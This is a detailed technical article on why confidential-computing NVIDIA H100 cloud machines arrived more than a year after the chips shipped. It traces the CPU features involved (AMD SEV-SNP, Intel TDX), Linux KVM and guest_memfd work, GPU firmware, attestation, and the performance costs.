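# The delay between confidential GPU hardware and usable cloud machines

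## What has to work before a confidential GPU can be rented

Confidential computing uses hardware features to hide a customer's data and code from the company whose computer runs them. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, was the first graphics processing unit (GPU) to support it. Amazon's cloud business made ordinary H100 machines generally available to rent on 26 July 2023 (AWS, 2023), and NVIDIA released trial software for the chip's confidential mode that same week. But customers had to wait more than a year to rent an H100 with that mode switched on and supported by the cloud provider for real work. Microsoft's Azure, the first cloud provider to offer this according to Su's *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines*, opened its service to everyone on 24 September 2024. Google Cloud followed on 31 July 2025. The chips already contained the protective circuits,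 so the delay must have come from what surrounds the chips.

### What the protection is for

Data on a rented computer may be at rest on a disk, in motion across a network, or in use by a processor. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's white paper on the feature, explains that data in use stayed exposed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) points out that a GPU's memory must also hold code and data unencrypted while the GPU works on them.

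For a language model, this matters most for the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. A company can upload them as an encrypted file over an encrypted connection. But before the model can answer questions, the rented virtual machine has to decrypt the file into main memory and copy the weights to the GPU, where they stay for as long as the service runs. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor (the host software that creates virtual machines and assigns them memory and devices) can read the main memory, and the host's administrators can read the GPU's memory through PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. Anyone who controls the host can therefore copy the weights without breaking any encryption.

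The adversary is anyone with that control: the cloud operator, one of its staff, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023), the notice that opened Azure's trial, listed the hypervisor, other host management code and unauthorized access by operators as threats. Gu and colleagues describe a stronger adversary, who may also control the boot firmware, tamper with traffic between the CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another.

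The protection does not prevent an operator from switching the machine off, and it is not designed to stop someone who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside. This second limit matters because the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. NVIDIA relies on the package to keep common physical tools away from that memory. Customers must also trust the chip makers. Gu and colleagues note that most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing code is closed, and that researchers have found a number of flaws in the AMD and Intel features that the GPU's protection depends on.

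### One request, five dependencies

Five things have to be in place, and no single company supplies them all:

- a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, meaning virtual machines whose memory and processor state the CPU protects from the host;
- a host kernel and hypervisor that can start such a machine with a GPU attached;
- GPU firmware that can put the GPU into confidential mode, in which it blocks the host from its memory and exchanges only encrypted data with the virtual machine;
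- a driver inside the customer's virtual machine that can work with a GPU in that mode;
- attestation, which is signed evidence of what hardware, firmware and settings the machine runs, for the customer to check before sending it any secrets.

To rent out an H100 for confidential computing, a cloud first needs a server whose CPU supports confidential virtual machines, through either AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. In its 2023 early-access announcement, NVIDIA listed two generations of AMD server processors as ready, but described TDX as itself in early access and enabled only for select customers. The GPU cannot make up for a missing CPU feature, because a model's weights pass through the virtual machine's memory on their way to the GPU, and the keys that encrypt the transfer are in the same memory. If the hypervisor can read that memory, encrypting the transfer does not protect the weights.

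The host then has to start the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, it should first check the CPU protection, secure boot, memory encryption and GPU firmware, and put the GPU into confidential mode. It assigns the GPU by passthrough, which gives one virtual machine direct use of the whole device. A host that lacks this software can offer an ordinary virtual machine with a GPU, or perhaps a confidential one without a GPU, but the company needs both. The software was immature in 2023. NVIDIA's example set-up for the trial used a modified pre-release version of the Linux 5.19 kernel, a particular development branch of QEMU (the program that runs the virtual machines) and minimum versions of the motherboard firmware. A researcher could assemble that on one server, but a large cloud would be very unlikely to put it on its production hosts.

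When the host requests confidential mode and resets the GPU, its firmware wipes the GPU's memory and turns on a hardware firewall before enabling the PCIe link. Without firmware that does this, the host could read the weights once they reached the GPU, even if they were encrypted on the way. The trial software required a minimum version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, so an H100 with an older version could not run it.

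Once the virtual machine is running, its driver loads and has to pass data to the GPU. A confidential virtual machine is meant to keep other devices out of its private memory, so the CPU blocks the GPU from reading it. The driver therefore encrypts the data and copies it to a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. An older driver cannot do this, so the company's model would not run, though its secrets would stay safe. With the right driver, most programs run unchanged, but NVIDIA (2025) lists several dozen functions of CUDA, its programming platform, that do not work in confidential mode. One of them lets the GPU directly use memory a program has already set aside.

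So far the company has to trust the cloud that all this is in place. A dishonest host could leave confidential mode off or load outdated firmware, and the model would give the same answers. Attestation lets the company check the GPU's setup. The GPU produces a signed report of its firmware and settings, and a verifier checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA through certificates that NVIDIA has not revoked. The verifier then compares the report with the reference measurements, which are NVIDIA's published values for approved firmware and drivers. If these checks pass, the company can release the key to its weights.

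In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. If the user does this by hand, the model will run, but without any proof of where it is running. Even a sound GPU can fail attestation because, as Nertney describes the process, NVIDIA's service rejects a machine if a reference file is missing. A prospective buyer of the H200, a later GPU of the same generation, raised this problem in *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum. The buyer cited a report that NVIDIA's service had no file for one version of the H200's firmware, and asked whether anyone had a complete set-up working.

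The parts also have to be compatible with each other. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* for Intel servers listed a very specific set of supported combinations, which it attributed to the market being new, and named a single validated version of the TDX code. NVIDIA's later guidance still warns that a configuration validated for one GPU generation, driver or firmware level is not automatically valid for another. Because the companies involved can work in parallel, the launch date depends mostly on when the last part is ready and how long the cloud provider needs to test the whole system.

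### Where a delay starts and ends

Seven milestones mark the way from a new chip to a confidential machine that anyone can rent.

| Milestone | What has happened | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip announced | NVIDIA has described the GPU and its features | Plan |
| Chip shipping | Server makers and clouds are receiving GPUs | Buy a server, whose confidential features stay idle until software for them exists |
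| Ordinary cloud machine generally available | A cloud rents out the GPU with confidential mode off | Run production work that the operator could read |
| Vendor early access | NVIDIA has released trial software for confidential mode | Try the mode on a suitable server, with test data |
| Vendor general availability | NVIDIA supports that software for production | Run confidential work on a suitable server |
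| Cloud preview | A cloud has opened a trial of its confidential machine, sometimes by sign-up only | Test the machine, without guarantees |
| Cloud general availability | A cloud offers the confidential machine to all customers | Rent it for production work |

The difference between a trial and a supported release is larger for confidential machines than for most products. Google Cloud says previews are for test environments only and usually come with no service or support commitments, while generally available products are open to all customers and ready for production. Microsoft went further for a preview of Azure's confidential virtual machines, warning that previews may have weaker security measures than its normal services and telling customers not to process personal or regulated data in them unless otherwise noted. NVIDIA likewise recommended its early-access software for "representative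 data and code only". People buy confidential machines mainly to handle sensitive data, so a preview lets them test the machines but not use them for their main purpose.

The milestones need not occur in the order shown in the table. Azure announced its preview on 15 November 2023, some months before NVIDIA declared its own software generally available. NVIDIA's announcement came no later than 30 April 2024, when NAND Research (2024) published a note linking to it. Because the stages can overlap, their durations cannot simply be added to give the total delay.

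The lag therefore depends on which dates are used as its start and end. Azure's confidential GPU machine became generally available in September 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft debuts ND H100 v5 virtual machines featuring Nvidia’s most powerful GPUs* (2023) reported that Azure's first ordinary H100 machines, the ND series for large-scale AI work, became generally available on 7 August 2023, thirteen and a half months earlier. But the confidential machine's closest ordinary relative is the NC series, which became generally available only on 18 March 2024, according to sherrywang (2024), in *New Azure NC H100 v5 VMs Optimized for Generative AI and HPC*. Measured from that date, the lag is about six months. Measured from the ND launch to the confidential machine's preview, it is a little over three months.

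These figures are all correct, but they measure different delays. The longest is how far customers with sensitive data were behind other H100 users on Azure. The six-month figure is closer to the extra time that confidentiality added on a similar product, but it is still rough because Microsoft may have chosen its launch dates for reasons unrelated to security. The three-month figure is for access to a trial, so it is little help in working out when anyone could put real data on the machine.

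### Available and usable

A cloud provider can declare a machine generally available while many customers still cannot use it for their intended work. Whether they can depends on how many GPUs each machine has, which regions offer it, how much capacity those regions have, whether attestation works and whether the machine is fast enough.

Azure's launch shows that a machine can be generally available but usable for only some customers. Microsoft gave the machine one H100 with 94 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 47 billion parameters would fill that memory and leave no room for the working memory it needs to run. Hande (2024), in *General Availability*, therefore recommended the machine for small-to-medium models, such as the speech recognizer Whisper. A company transcribing private calls could use it from the first day if it could work from one of the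 two regions that had it, in the eastern United States and western Europe, but a company whose model needed eight GPUs could not. Google's machine also had a single H100 and was offered in three zones, which are named in Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. Capacity is harder to judge from outside, because a listed region shows only that the cloud has some machines there, and a customer who needs fifty may still find none free.

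Attestation can stop working after launch. In July 2025 Google Cloud reported that confidential virtual machines with SEV-SNP or TDX had not supported remote attestation since 20 June if they ran either of two recent operating-system versions. It advised customers to go back to older versions. The machines remained generally available.

The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. NVIDIA said in 2023 that encrypted data could move between the CPU and GPU at roughly 4 GB per second, limited by the CPU's encryption speed. Computation inside the GPU runs at full speed, so a service that loads its model once and then mostly computes should lose little. Hande found negligible overhead for most of the models tested on Azure's machine, but higher overhead for small models. NVIDIA now advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance.

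Confidential mode slows a service more if it keeps changing models, because each change sends a full set of weights through the bottleneck. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested this case in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters taking turns on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher with confidential mode off. With a 40-second limit, about half of requests finished in time in confidential mode, compared with 70% without it. With an 80-second limit, more than 90% finished in time in both modes. An overnight job could tolerate the slowdown, but a live service that often swaps models might well need more GPUs to keep up.

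## Confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors, 2020 to 2026

A GPU's confidential mode does not protect model weights if the hypervisor can read them unencrypted in the virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA's driver, which encrypts the data and commands sent to the GPU, also runs in that memory. A hypervisor that can also write to this memory could alter the software that checks the GPU's attestation report, causing the customer to send secrets to a GPU with confidential mode off.

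A confidential GPU needs a CPU that stops the hypervisor from reading or tampering with the virtual machine's memory. AMD has sold such processors since March 2021, before NVIDIA announced the H100. Intel did not sell them to all customers until December 2023. Linux developers accepted the code for hosting these virtual machines later still, in July 2024 for AMD and in May 2025 for Intel.

### AMD's SEV and SEV-SNP

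AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016. In a white paper on its successor, SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) describes how both work. Under SEV, a hardware random number generator produces a separate encryption key for each virtual machine, and software cannot read the keys. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so a hypervisor that reads the same memory gets only ciphertext. The virtual machine marks most of its pages (blocks of memory, usually 4 KB each) as private and leaves a few shared so that it can exchange data with disks, network cards and GPUs. In 2017 AMD added SEV-ES, which also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever control passes from the virtual machine to the hypervisor.

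Encryption does not stop the hypervisor from changing memory, though. The processor uses two sets of page tables to find a virtual machine's data. The virtual machine's own tables translate a program's address into a guest address, which the virtual machine treats as a real location in memory. The hypervisor's nested page tables then translate the guest address into the actual location. Under SEV, the hypervisor can edit the nested tables freely and write to any page. Without the key it cannot easily insert data of its choice, but it can overwrite a page with junk, restore an old copy, make two guest pages share one physical page, or change which physical page a guest page maps to.

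Suppose the virtual machine withdraws a user's permission to download a model. A hypervisor that earlier saved the encrypted memory page storing that permission can write it back to the same place, where it decrypts correctly, and the user has permission again. The attacker would need a good idea of what the page contained, but would not have to decrypt anything.

AMD designed SEV and SEV-ES for a hypervisor that is "benign but vulnerable", one that may have bugs but is not trying to attack the virtual machine. That assumption is too weak for a customer who wants protection from the cloud operator. For SEV-SNP, AMD assumed that the hypervisor, the host's firmware and the attached devices may all be malicious and working together.

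SEV-SNP is designed to ensure that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor enforces this with a reverse map table, which has an entry for every page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine, or AMD's security processor. If the owner is a virtual machine, the entry also records the page's guest address. When software tries to write to a page, the processor checks the entry and blocks the write unless it comes from the owner. This prevents the hypervisor from putting back old data or writing junk. The hypervisor also can't make two guest pages share a physical page, because each entry holds only one guest address.

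Swapping the physical page behind a guest page is harder to prevent, because the hypervisor must be able to assign memory. SEV-SNP splits the assignment into two steps. The hypervisor assigns a page with a new processor instruction, which marks the page as not yet validated. The virtual machine then accepts the page with another instruction, which only the virtual machine can use on its own memory. As AMD engineers Kalra and Roth (2022) explained to KVM developers in *SEV-SNP*, if the hypervisor later puts a different page at the same guest address, that page is unvalidated, and the virtual machine's next access raises an exception. Because the virtual machine's software has already accepted a page at that address, it can detect the swap and refuse the new page.

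On AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still writes the nested page tables, but the processor checks them against a table that the hypervisor cannot edit directly. SEV-SNP does not stop someone from tampering with the memory bus while the machine runs, or from learning about a program by watching which pages it uses. AMD left both attacks out of scope.

### Intel's TDX

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) also encrypts the virtual machine's memory, but moves control of the important page tables from the hypervisor to the TDX module. The CPU attests this software module, according to *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* in the Linux kernel documentation.

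Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, described the arrangement in *Merge branch 'kvm-tdx-initial' into HEAD*, when he added support for Intel's TDX. The TDX module runs in a special processor mode, and each virtual machine's address space has a private half and a shared half. KVM manages the page tables for the shared half as usual, but has to call the module to make each change to the private half's tables. It keeps a mirror copy of the private tables for quick lookups, and has to apply every change to both copies.

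This gives the hypervisor less to tamper with, but KVM needed new ways to do several basic jobs that now go through the module. Bonzini's list includes creating the virtual machine, starting and stopping its processors, delivering interrupts and handling its requests to the host.

### When customers could buy the processors

Every processor in AMD's EPYC 7003 series, code-named Milan and on sale from March 2021, supports SEV-SNP. So does the next generation, Genoa. A company building a confidential H100 server could therefore use an ordinary AMD processor, as long as the motherboard firmware let it turn SEV-SNP on.

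Intel's first processors with TDX were harder to get. On 10 January 2023 Intel launched its fourth-generation Xeon server processors, code-named Sapphire Rapids, and said TDX would debut with Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud (TMCnet, 2023). Only custom versions made for selected cloud providers supported TDX, and Intel never made those versions generally available. NVIDIA's guide to setting up the H100 on Intel servers includes a system log from one of them, a Xeon Platinum 8480CTDX.

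TDX became generally available with the fifth-generation Xeon, Emerald Rapids, which Intel launched on 14 December 2023. Intel announced that all server makers and cloud providers would now have TDX (AIwire, 2023). For the eleven months between the two launches, anyone outside the selected group effectively had to use AMD for a confidential H100. Owners who had already paired H100s with standard fourth-generation Xeons would still need different processors to use confidential mode. When NVIDIA declared its software ready for production in spring 2024, it listed only Emerald Rapids among Intel processors.

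### Keeping Linux out of its guests' memory

Linux could run inside these virtual machines well before it could host them. Version 5.19, released in July 2022, included guest support for both SEV-SNP and TDX. Host support took more work because KVM's usual way of managing memory requires the host to be able to use all of it.

Normally a program on the host, such as QEMU, sets aside memory for a virtual machine and maps it into its own address space. KVM then gives the virtual machine access to the same memory. In *Guest-first memory for KVM*, Corbet (2023) explains that KVM did not give a virtual machine more access to its memory than the host program had, so the host program had to be able to write to any page the virtual machine needed to write to.

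For a confidential virtual machine, this is dangerous to the host. On AMD, according to Kalra and Roth, Linux kills a host program that writes to a private page, and the host crashes if the kernel itself makes the write. On Intel, a write by a host program can trigger a machine check, the signal that processors use for serious hardware errors. The customer's data would remain secret in each case, but a cloud provider could hardly accept that one mistake in the host software could take down a server running other customers' machines.

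Developers spent more than three years looking for a solution. In 2020 they proposed letting a virtual machine ask the host to unmap parts of its memory, but the work ran into problems and never entered the standard kernel. By 2022 another proposal would give virtual machines private memory that host programs could not map at all. AMD's engineers were already on the sixth version of their SEV-SNP host code, which did not use this method. They built an alternative version that did, and planned to maintain both until the Linux community decided which method to use.

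The kernel developers eventually adopted a solution called guest_memfd. The host program requests memory that belongs to one virtual machine from KVM, and receives a handle it can use to manage that memory but not to map, read or write it. The proposal that Corbet described had already gone through 13 revisions and contained 35 patches with nearly 3,000 lines of code. Bonzini (2023), in *[PATCH v14 00/34] KVM* admitted that the approach had not been the developers' "first, second, or even third choice", but concluded after many failed attempts that it was the simplest and most robust. guest_memfd entered Linux 6.8 in early 2024. Support for SEV-SNP and TDX was still on Bonzini's list of later work.

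A GPU passed through to one of these confidential virtual machines may access only shared pages, including the bounce buffers. The set of shared pages changes as the virtual machine runs, and the host has to update the GPU's access each time. On an ordinary virtual machine, the host only has to set up access once because it can give the GPU all of the machine's memory.

*The state of guest_memfd* (Corbet, 2025) reports from a developers' meeting that managing private and shared memory was still causing trouble in April 2025. Linux usually converted memory between private and shared one 4 KB page at a time, which broke up the larger blocks that work better for the host. Conversion could also double the virtual machine's memory use. Making a shared page private was harder than the reverse because the host first had to make sure that nothing was still using the page. Devices generally could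 not access private memory directly, and developers were still working on a way for trusted devices to do so.

NVIDIA had to work around some of these problems itself. Its guide to building the host software for AMD servers required two extra kernel patches for GPU support. Judging by their file names, the patches change how Linux handles page faults and page sizes in the IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach. On Intel servers, the administrator had to raise a limit on the number of memory mappings for devices.

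The slow review probably had several causes. The new memory system had to suit AMD, Intel and a separate Linux project for protected virtual machines, not all of which rely on encryption. It also changed code that KVM uses for ordinary virtual machines and on other kinds of processor, so a mistake could have affected people with no interest in confidential computing. The work also had to happen in order, so more engineers might have shortened some steps but could not have done them all at once. AMD's and Intel's final code both depended on guest_memfd, and Intel's also used changes to KVM's general memory code that arrived only in Linux 6.14.

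### The mainline releases

Linux gained support for AMD's SEV-SNP in two parts. The code that prepares the processor was merged into Linux 6.9 in March 2024. The note in Torvalds's *Merge tag 'x86_sev_for_v6.9_rc1'* explained that the KVM part had missed the deadline and should follow in the next release. It was merged one release later than that, in July 2024, according to Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11*. The first suitable processors had gone on sale more than three years earlier.

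Even then, the support was basic. A virtual machine could request an attestation report, but the host could not yet supply the certificates needed to check the report's signature, so the customer had to get them some other way. The developers were still discussing how the host program should provide them.

Linus Torvalds merged Intel's code later, on 29 May 2025, for Linux 6.16. It comprised 6,000 lines and more than 100 commits, according to Bonzini's summary in the *History log of /linux/arch/x86/kvm/vmx/tdx.h*. The merge came over 28 months after Intel launched its first TDX processors and more than 17 months after it made them generally available.

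Most companies use a Linux distribution, which packages the kernel with other software and supports the combination, so they may not have a working host as soon as a feature reaches the mainline kernel. Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD* dates its support for SEV-SNP hosts to version 25.04, released in April 2025, because QEMU and the firmware that starts the virtual machine also had to support the feature. Ubuntu had supported SEV-SNP guests a year earlier. Red Hat began adding the TDX code to version 9.7 of its distribution, but according to a developer's note in GitLab's *Backport TDX support for KVM*, the feature would stay off for the time being because it depended on TDX support for kexec, the function that starts a new kernel from a running one, which was not ready.

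### What NVIDIA asked operators to run

NVIDIA could not wait for the mainline Linux releases, so it told operators to use vendor forks. These are modified versions of Linux that contain code the main project has not accepted.

| Date of NVIDIA's requirements | Host kernel on AMD | Host kernel on Intel |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Modified pre-release of 5.19 | None listed |
| February 2024 | AMD's fork of 5.19, with two extra patches | Intel's fork of 6.2 |
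| August 2025 | 6.11 or later | Vendor fork of 6.12 |
| 2026 | 6.17 or later, as supplied with Ubuntu 25.10 | 6.17 or later, as supplied with Ubuntu 25.10 |

NVIDIA expected the forks to disappear sooner. When it announced that its software was ready for production, NVIDIA wrote that Linux 6.9 "should support host and guest". NVIDIA's *Hardware / Semiconductor* listing dates the announcement to 25 April 2024. But the KVM code had already missed that release, so an operator who installed Linux 6.9 on an AMD server would still have been unable to start a SEV-SNP virtual machine.

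By August 2025, NVIDIA required mainline Linux 6.11, the first version with the necessary support, or later on AMD processors. On Intel, it still required a fork of 6.12, although the TDX code had entered mainline Linux in May. This was probably because Linux 6.16, the first release to contain that code, was only a few weeks old and NVIDIA had not had time to test it. The same kernel requirements applied to the H100 and the two newer Blackwell models that NVIDIA supported.

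The 2026 requirements come from NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its design for running confidential containers. They are the first to list a standard Ubuntu kernel for both AMD and Intel processors. NVIDIA also required a patched version of QEMU, so the host software was still not entirely standard.

### What a fork costs

Setting up a forked Linux kernel was tedious but manageable. On an AMD server, NVIDIA's early guide required the operator to turn on several firmware settings, download AMD's development branch, edit its build script, build the kernel, apply NVIDIA's patches and build it again. The processor's security firmware might also need an update. On an Intel server, the operator had to install the modified kernel before turning on TDX, because Ubuntu 22.04's normal kernel would not start with TDX enabled. NVIDIA advised operators to rerun the same command if a build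 failed.

Maintaining the fork is a bigger burden for a cloud provider with thousands of servers. Linux developers release security fixes for the main project and its supported versions. Someone then has to adapt each fix to the fork and check that confidential virtual machines and GPUs still work. AMD's fork was based on a Linux version already a year old when NVIDIA released its trial software, so fixes would have become harder to transfer over time. NVIDIA supported only one branch from AMD and one tagged version from Intel, which left operators little freedom to move to newer code.

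Some ordinary data center functions were also missing. Cloud providers often use live migration to move a running virtual machine to another server before they repair or update the first one. According to the log in NVIDIA's Intel guide, the TDX software did not support this. On AMD, restarting the virtual machine from inside shut it down, and the host had to launch it again. Both limitations mean that routine maintenance may interrupt a cloud provider's customers.

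Moving to the mainline kernel removes much, but not all, of this work. The TDX module, for example, needs its own updates. In May 2026, the Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH v10 00/25] Runtime TDX module update support* was in its tenth version. The code is meant to update the module without stopping the virtual machines that depend on it, and its developers hoped to get it into Linux 7.2. Operators also need management software that can request the right kind of virtual machine. OpenStack, which many organizations use to run private clouds, added TDX support only in version 34.0.0, according to OpenStack's *Intel TDX (Intel Trust Domain Extensions)*.

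### Clouds with their own hypervisors

Microsoft's Azure uses a version of Hyper-V rather than KVM. NVIDIA listed both Hyper-V and KVM as supported in April 2024. The processors impose the same rules on both, so Hyper-V also has to assign pages through AMD's reverse map table, go through the TDX module on Intel, track which pages are shared, and prevent Microsoft's management software from accessing the private ones. Microsoft could learn from the Linux work, but would have had to write most of its own code because KVM's depends so closely on Linux's memory management.

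The advantage is that a cloud provider can make these changes without the Linux community's agreement and write the code for only the servers it owns. A provider that uses KVM can do something similar by maintaining a private fork, if it has enough engineers.

The dates suggest that large clouds did not wait for mainline Linux. In December 2023, Intel (2023) described TDX as already available from selected cloud providers, almost a year and a half before KVM's mainline code could host it. Mainline Linux's slow progress therefore cannot alone explain why large clouds took so long to offer confidential H100s. It held back smaller providers and companies with their own servers much more, because they had to rely on somebody else's fork or wait.

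## From the A100 trial to supported H100 software, 2021 to April 2024

A cloud with a suitable processor and hypervisor still needed a GPU that could keep the host out of its memory. NVIDIA first built a partial version of this protection for the A100, the H100's predecessor, and Microsoft offered it to Azure customers who signed up for a trial. The H100 had the circuits for the full version when it began shipping in autumn 2022, but NVIDIA did not release software to use them until July 2023, or a version it supported for production until February 2024.

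### Ampere Protected Memory

The A100's protection grew out of a feature for playing films. *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues, 2023) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs could already set aside part of their memory for decrypted video. If any part of the chip except the unit that sends the picture to the screen reads from that area and then tries to write outside it, the GPU raises an error. A viewer can therefore watch the film but can't easily copy it. When confidential computing appeared, a few of NVIDIA's engineers wondered whether a similar area could hold a cloud customer's data.

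New firmware let the A100 provide some of the protections of confidential computing. The firmware created a protected area in GPU memory. Only SEC2, a small security processor on the chip, could read from that area and write outside it, and it encrypted the data before writing it out. NVIDIA named the feature Ampere Protected Memory, after the A100's chip design, to distinguish it from full confidential computing.

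Microsoft says that when the driver loaded, it checked a signed report of the GPU's firmware and agreed on a secret key with SEC2. The driver then sent encrypted data through a bounce buffer to SEC2, which decrypted it and copied it into the protected area. The H100 uses much the same route, but has dedicated encryption hardware for most of the copying.

Ampere Protected Memory kept data secret but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. If a hospital had used it when analyzing scans, a malicious host could not have read the scans as they crossed to the GPU, but might have read the analysis program or changed it to give wrong results.

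The virtual machines in the Azure trial also had weaker protection than the ones the H100 needs. Microsoft's design called for the driver to run inside a confidential virtual machine. But *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft, lists the trial's isolation method as Trusted Launch, which checks the software a virtual machine starts with but does not encrypt its memory. The hypervisor could therefore have read the hospital's scans before the driver encrypted them.

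Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Computing with NVIDIA GPUs for Trustworthy AI* invited customers to sign up for a preview of machines with up to four A100s, and said the company had worked closely with NVIDIA on them over the previous year. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud date the preview to spring 2022, so the joint work must have begun by 2021. Bosch, one of Microsoft's partners, wanted to train self-driving software on street footage that showed people's faces and license plates.

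The trial was still a limited preview in March 2023. By then Microsoft was preparing to replace it with the H100, and had used customers' feedback on the trial's limitations to press for stronger guarantees. The A100 machines let the companies practice attestation and encrypted transfers on real hardware, but they did not give customers a way to hide their data from Azure.

### A late addition to the H100

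Closing the gaps in code protection and integrity required new circuits. Dhanuskodi and colleagues recall that the H100's hardware development was already at a late stage when they asked for these circuits, and that teams across NVIDIA "pulled together to find a way". If they had asked much later, the feature would probably have had to wait for the next generation, because circuits cannot be added to finished chips. The late start may also have left less time to write the software, but the engineers do not blame it for the delay that followed.

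NVIDIA announced the H100 at its developer conference in March 2022 and promised it for the third quarter of the year, according to insideHPC's *At GTC NVIDIA Launches Hopper Architecture and 80 Billion Transistor GPU* (2022). It missed that date slightly. On 20 September, NVIDIA (2022) announced that the H100 was in full production and that its partners would release the first products in October. (The same announcement gives the month of the chip's unveiling as April, which is wrong.)

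NVIDIA's financial results confirm that H100 shipments began in the quarter that ended on 30 October 2022. On the November earnings call (*NVDA 3Q23 transcript*), the company told investors that systems from Dell and other leading server makers were available from that month. NVIDIA's own H100 computers took longer, and in March 2023 the company described them as in full production and "coming soon" to businesses.

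NVIDIA promoted confidential computing well before anyone could use it on an H100. Its September 2022 announcement, also published as insideHPC's *NVIDIA Hopper in Full Production* (2022), listed the feature among the chip's main innovations. Around the H100's launch, Microsoft wrote that the new design would protect the confidentiality and integrity of data and AI models. Both companies were describing what the hardware could support. A company that bought an H100 in autumn 2022 for its confidential mode would have waited about nine months for trial software.

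### From reset to first computation

To use confidential mode, a cloud has to prepare a GPU it controls so that it can no longer see inside. The host first chooses the mode, even though the customer does not trust the host. It can send the command over PCIe or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to run the machine remotely. A memory chip on the card stores the setting.

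Confidential mode on the H100 can be off, on, or in a developer setting for measuring program speed. The developer setting uses the same encrypted routes as normal confidential mode but removes some of the protection, so it is unsuitable for secrets. A dishonest host could choose it, but the attestation report shows which mode the GPU is in.

A GPU cannot change modes while running, so the host has to reset it. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that every reset erases the GPU's memory and keys, whichever mode it was in before, and that the host cannot reach the memory until the erasure is complete. Otherwise, a cloud provider could switch confidential mode off after a customer had loaded a model and read what was left in memory.

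The GPU then boots its firmware in stages. The first security processor to start checks NVIDIA's signature on its own firmware, and on some boards a separate chip checks it too. The security processor later checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the driver in the customer's virtual machine sends the system processor's firmware to the GPU each time the driver loads. NVIDIA usually ships the driver and this firmware together.

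A valid signature proves that NVIDIA wrote the firmware, but old versions with known flaws also have valid signatures. The GPU therefore also measures its firmware and settings by computing a short fingerprint of each and storing it for the attestation report. The H100 has room for 64 measurements. Ideally, NVIDIA's engineers would have measured all memory and every register (a small storage location that controls or reports what the hardware does). That was impractical, partly because NVIDIA would have had to publish a correct value for everything, so they chose the registers that matter most for security.

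Before the GPU opens its PCIe link, its firmware turns most of the GPU's memory into a protected region. One hardware firewall stops the CPU from reading that region over PCIe, and another stops other GPUs from reading it over NVLink. The GPU's compute engines can work on unencrypted data inside the region but cannot write it anywhere else. Only the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, can write data outside the region, and they must encrypt it on the way out.

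The firewall also hides most of the GPU's registers from the host. The host needs a few of them to manage the GPU, for example to reset it, but others could help it steal data or interfere with the customer's work. NVIDIA added a new circuit to separate the two groups.

Gu and colleagues tested this circuit by trying to read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 8% of reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, only 1,042 did (about 0.02%), and nearly all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA does not publish the functions of the registers that are still readable, so outsiders cannot confirm that all of them are harmless.

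Next, the driver and the GPU need encryption keys that are hidden from the host, even though the host carries every message between them. They use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties compute a shared secret without sending it. An eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot feasibly calculate the secret. The driver must also verify that it is communicating with a real GPU rather than a program running on the host. Each H100 can prove its identity with a private key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacturing.

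The driver and GPU derive all their other keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys, 32 of them for the copy engines. The H100 has eight of these engines for secure transfers, and each uses four keys, one for each direction at each of two software levels, ordinary programs and the operating system.

The GPU allows only one such session per reset. On an ordinary machine, the driver clears its record of the GPU's state when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, this would destroy the keys, and the customer could not continue until the host reset and wiped the GPU. Nertney therefore tells developers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

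The customer can now send the GPU a model through the bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU checks that nobody has altered the encrypted weights, decrypts them and writes them to the protected region. Results return by the same route in reverse. The driver also encrypts or signs the programs and commands it sends to the GPU. Ampere Protected Memory had left these unprotected.

The encryption has to prevent the host from replaying messages as well as reading them. The driver and the GPU each keep a count of the messages they have exchanged, and the count is one of the inputs to the encryption. The GPU decrypts each message using its own count, not one supplied by the sender. If the host records an encrypted command and sends it again later, the GPU's count no longer matches the one used to encrypt the command, so the GPU rejects it.

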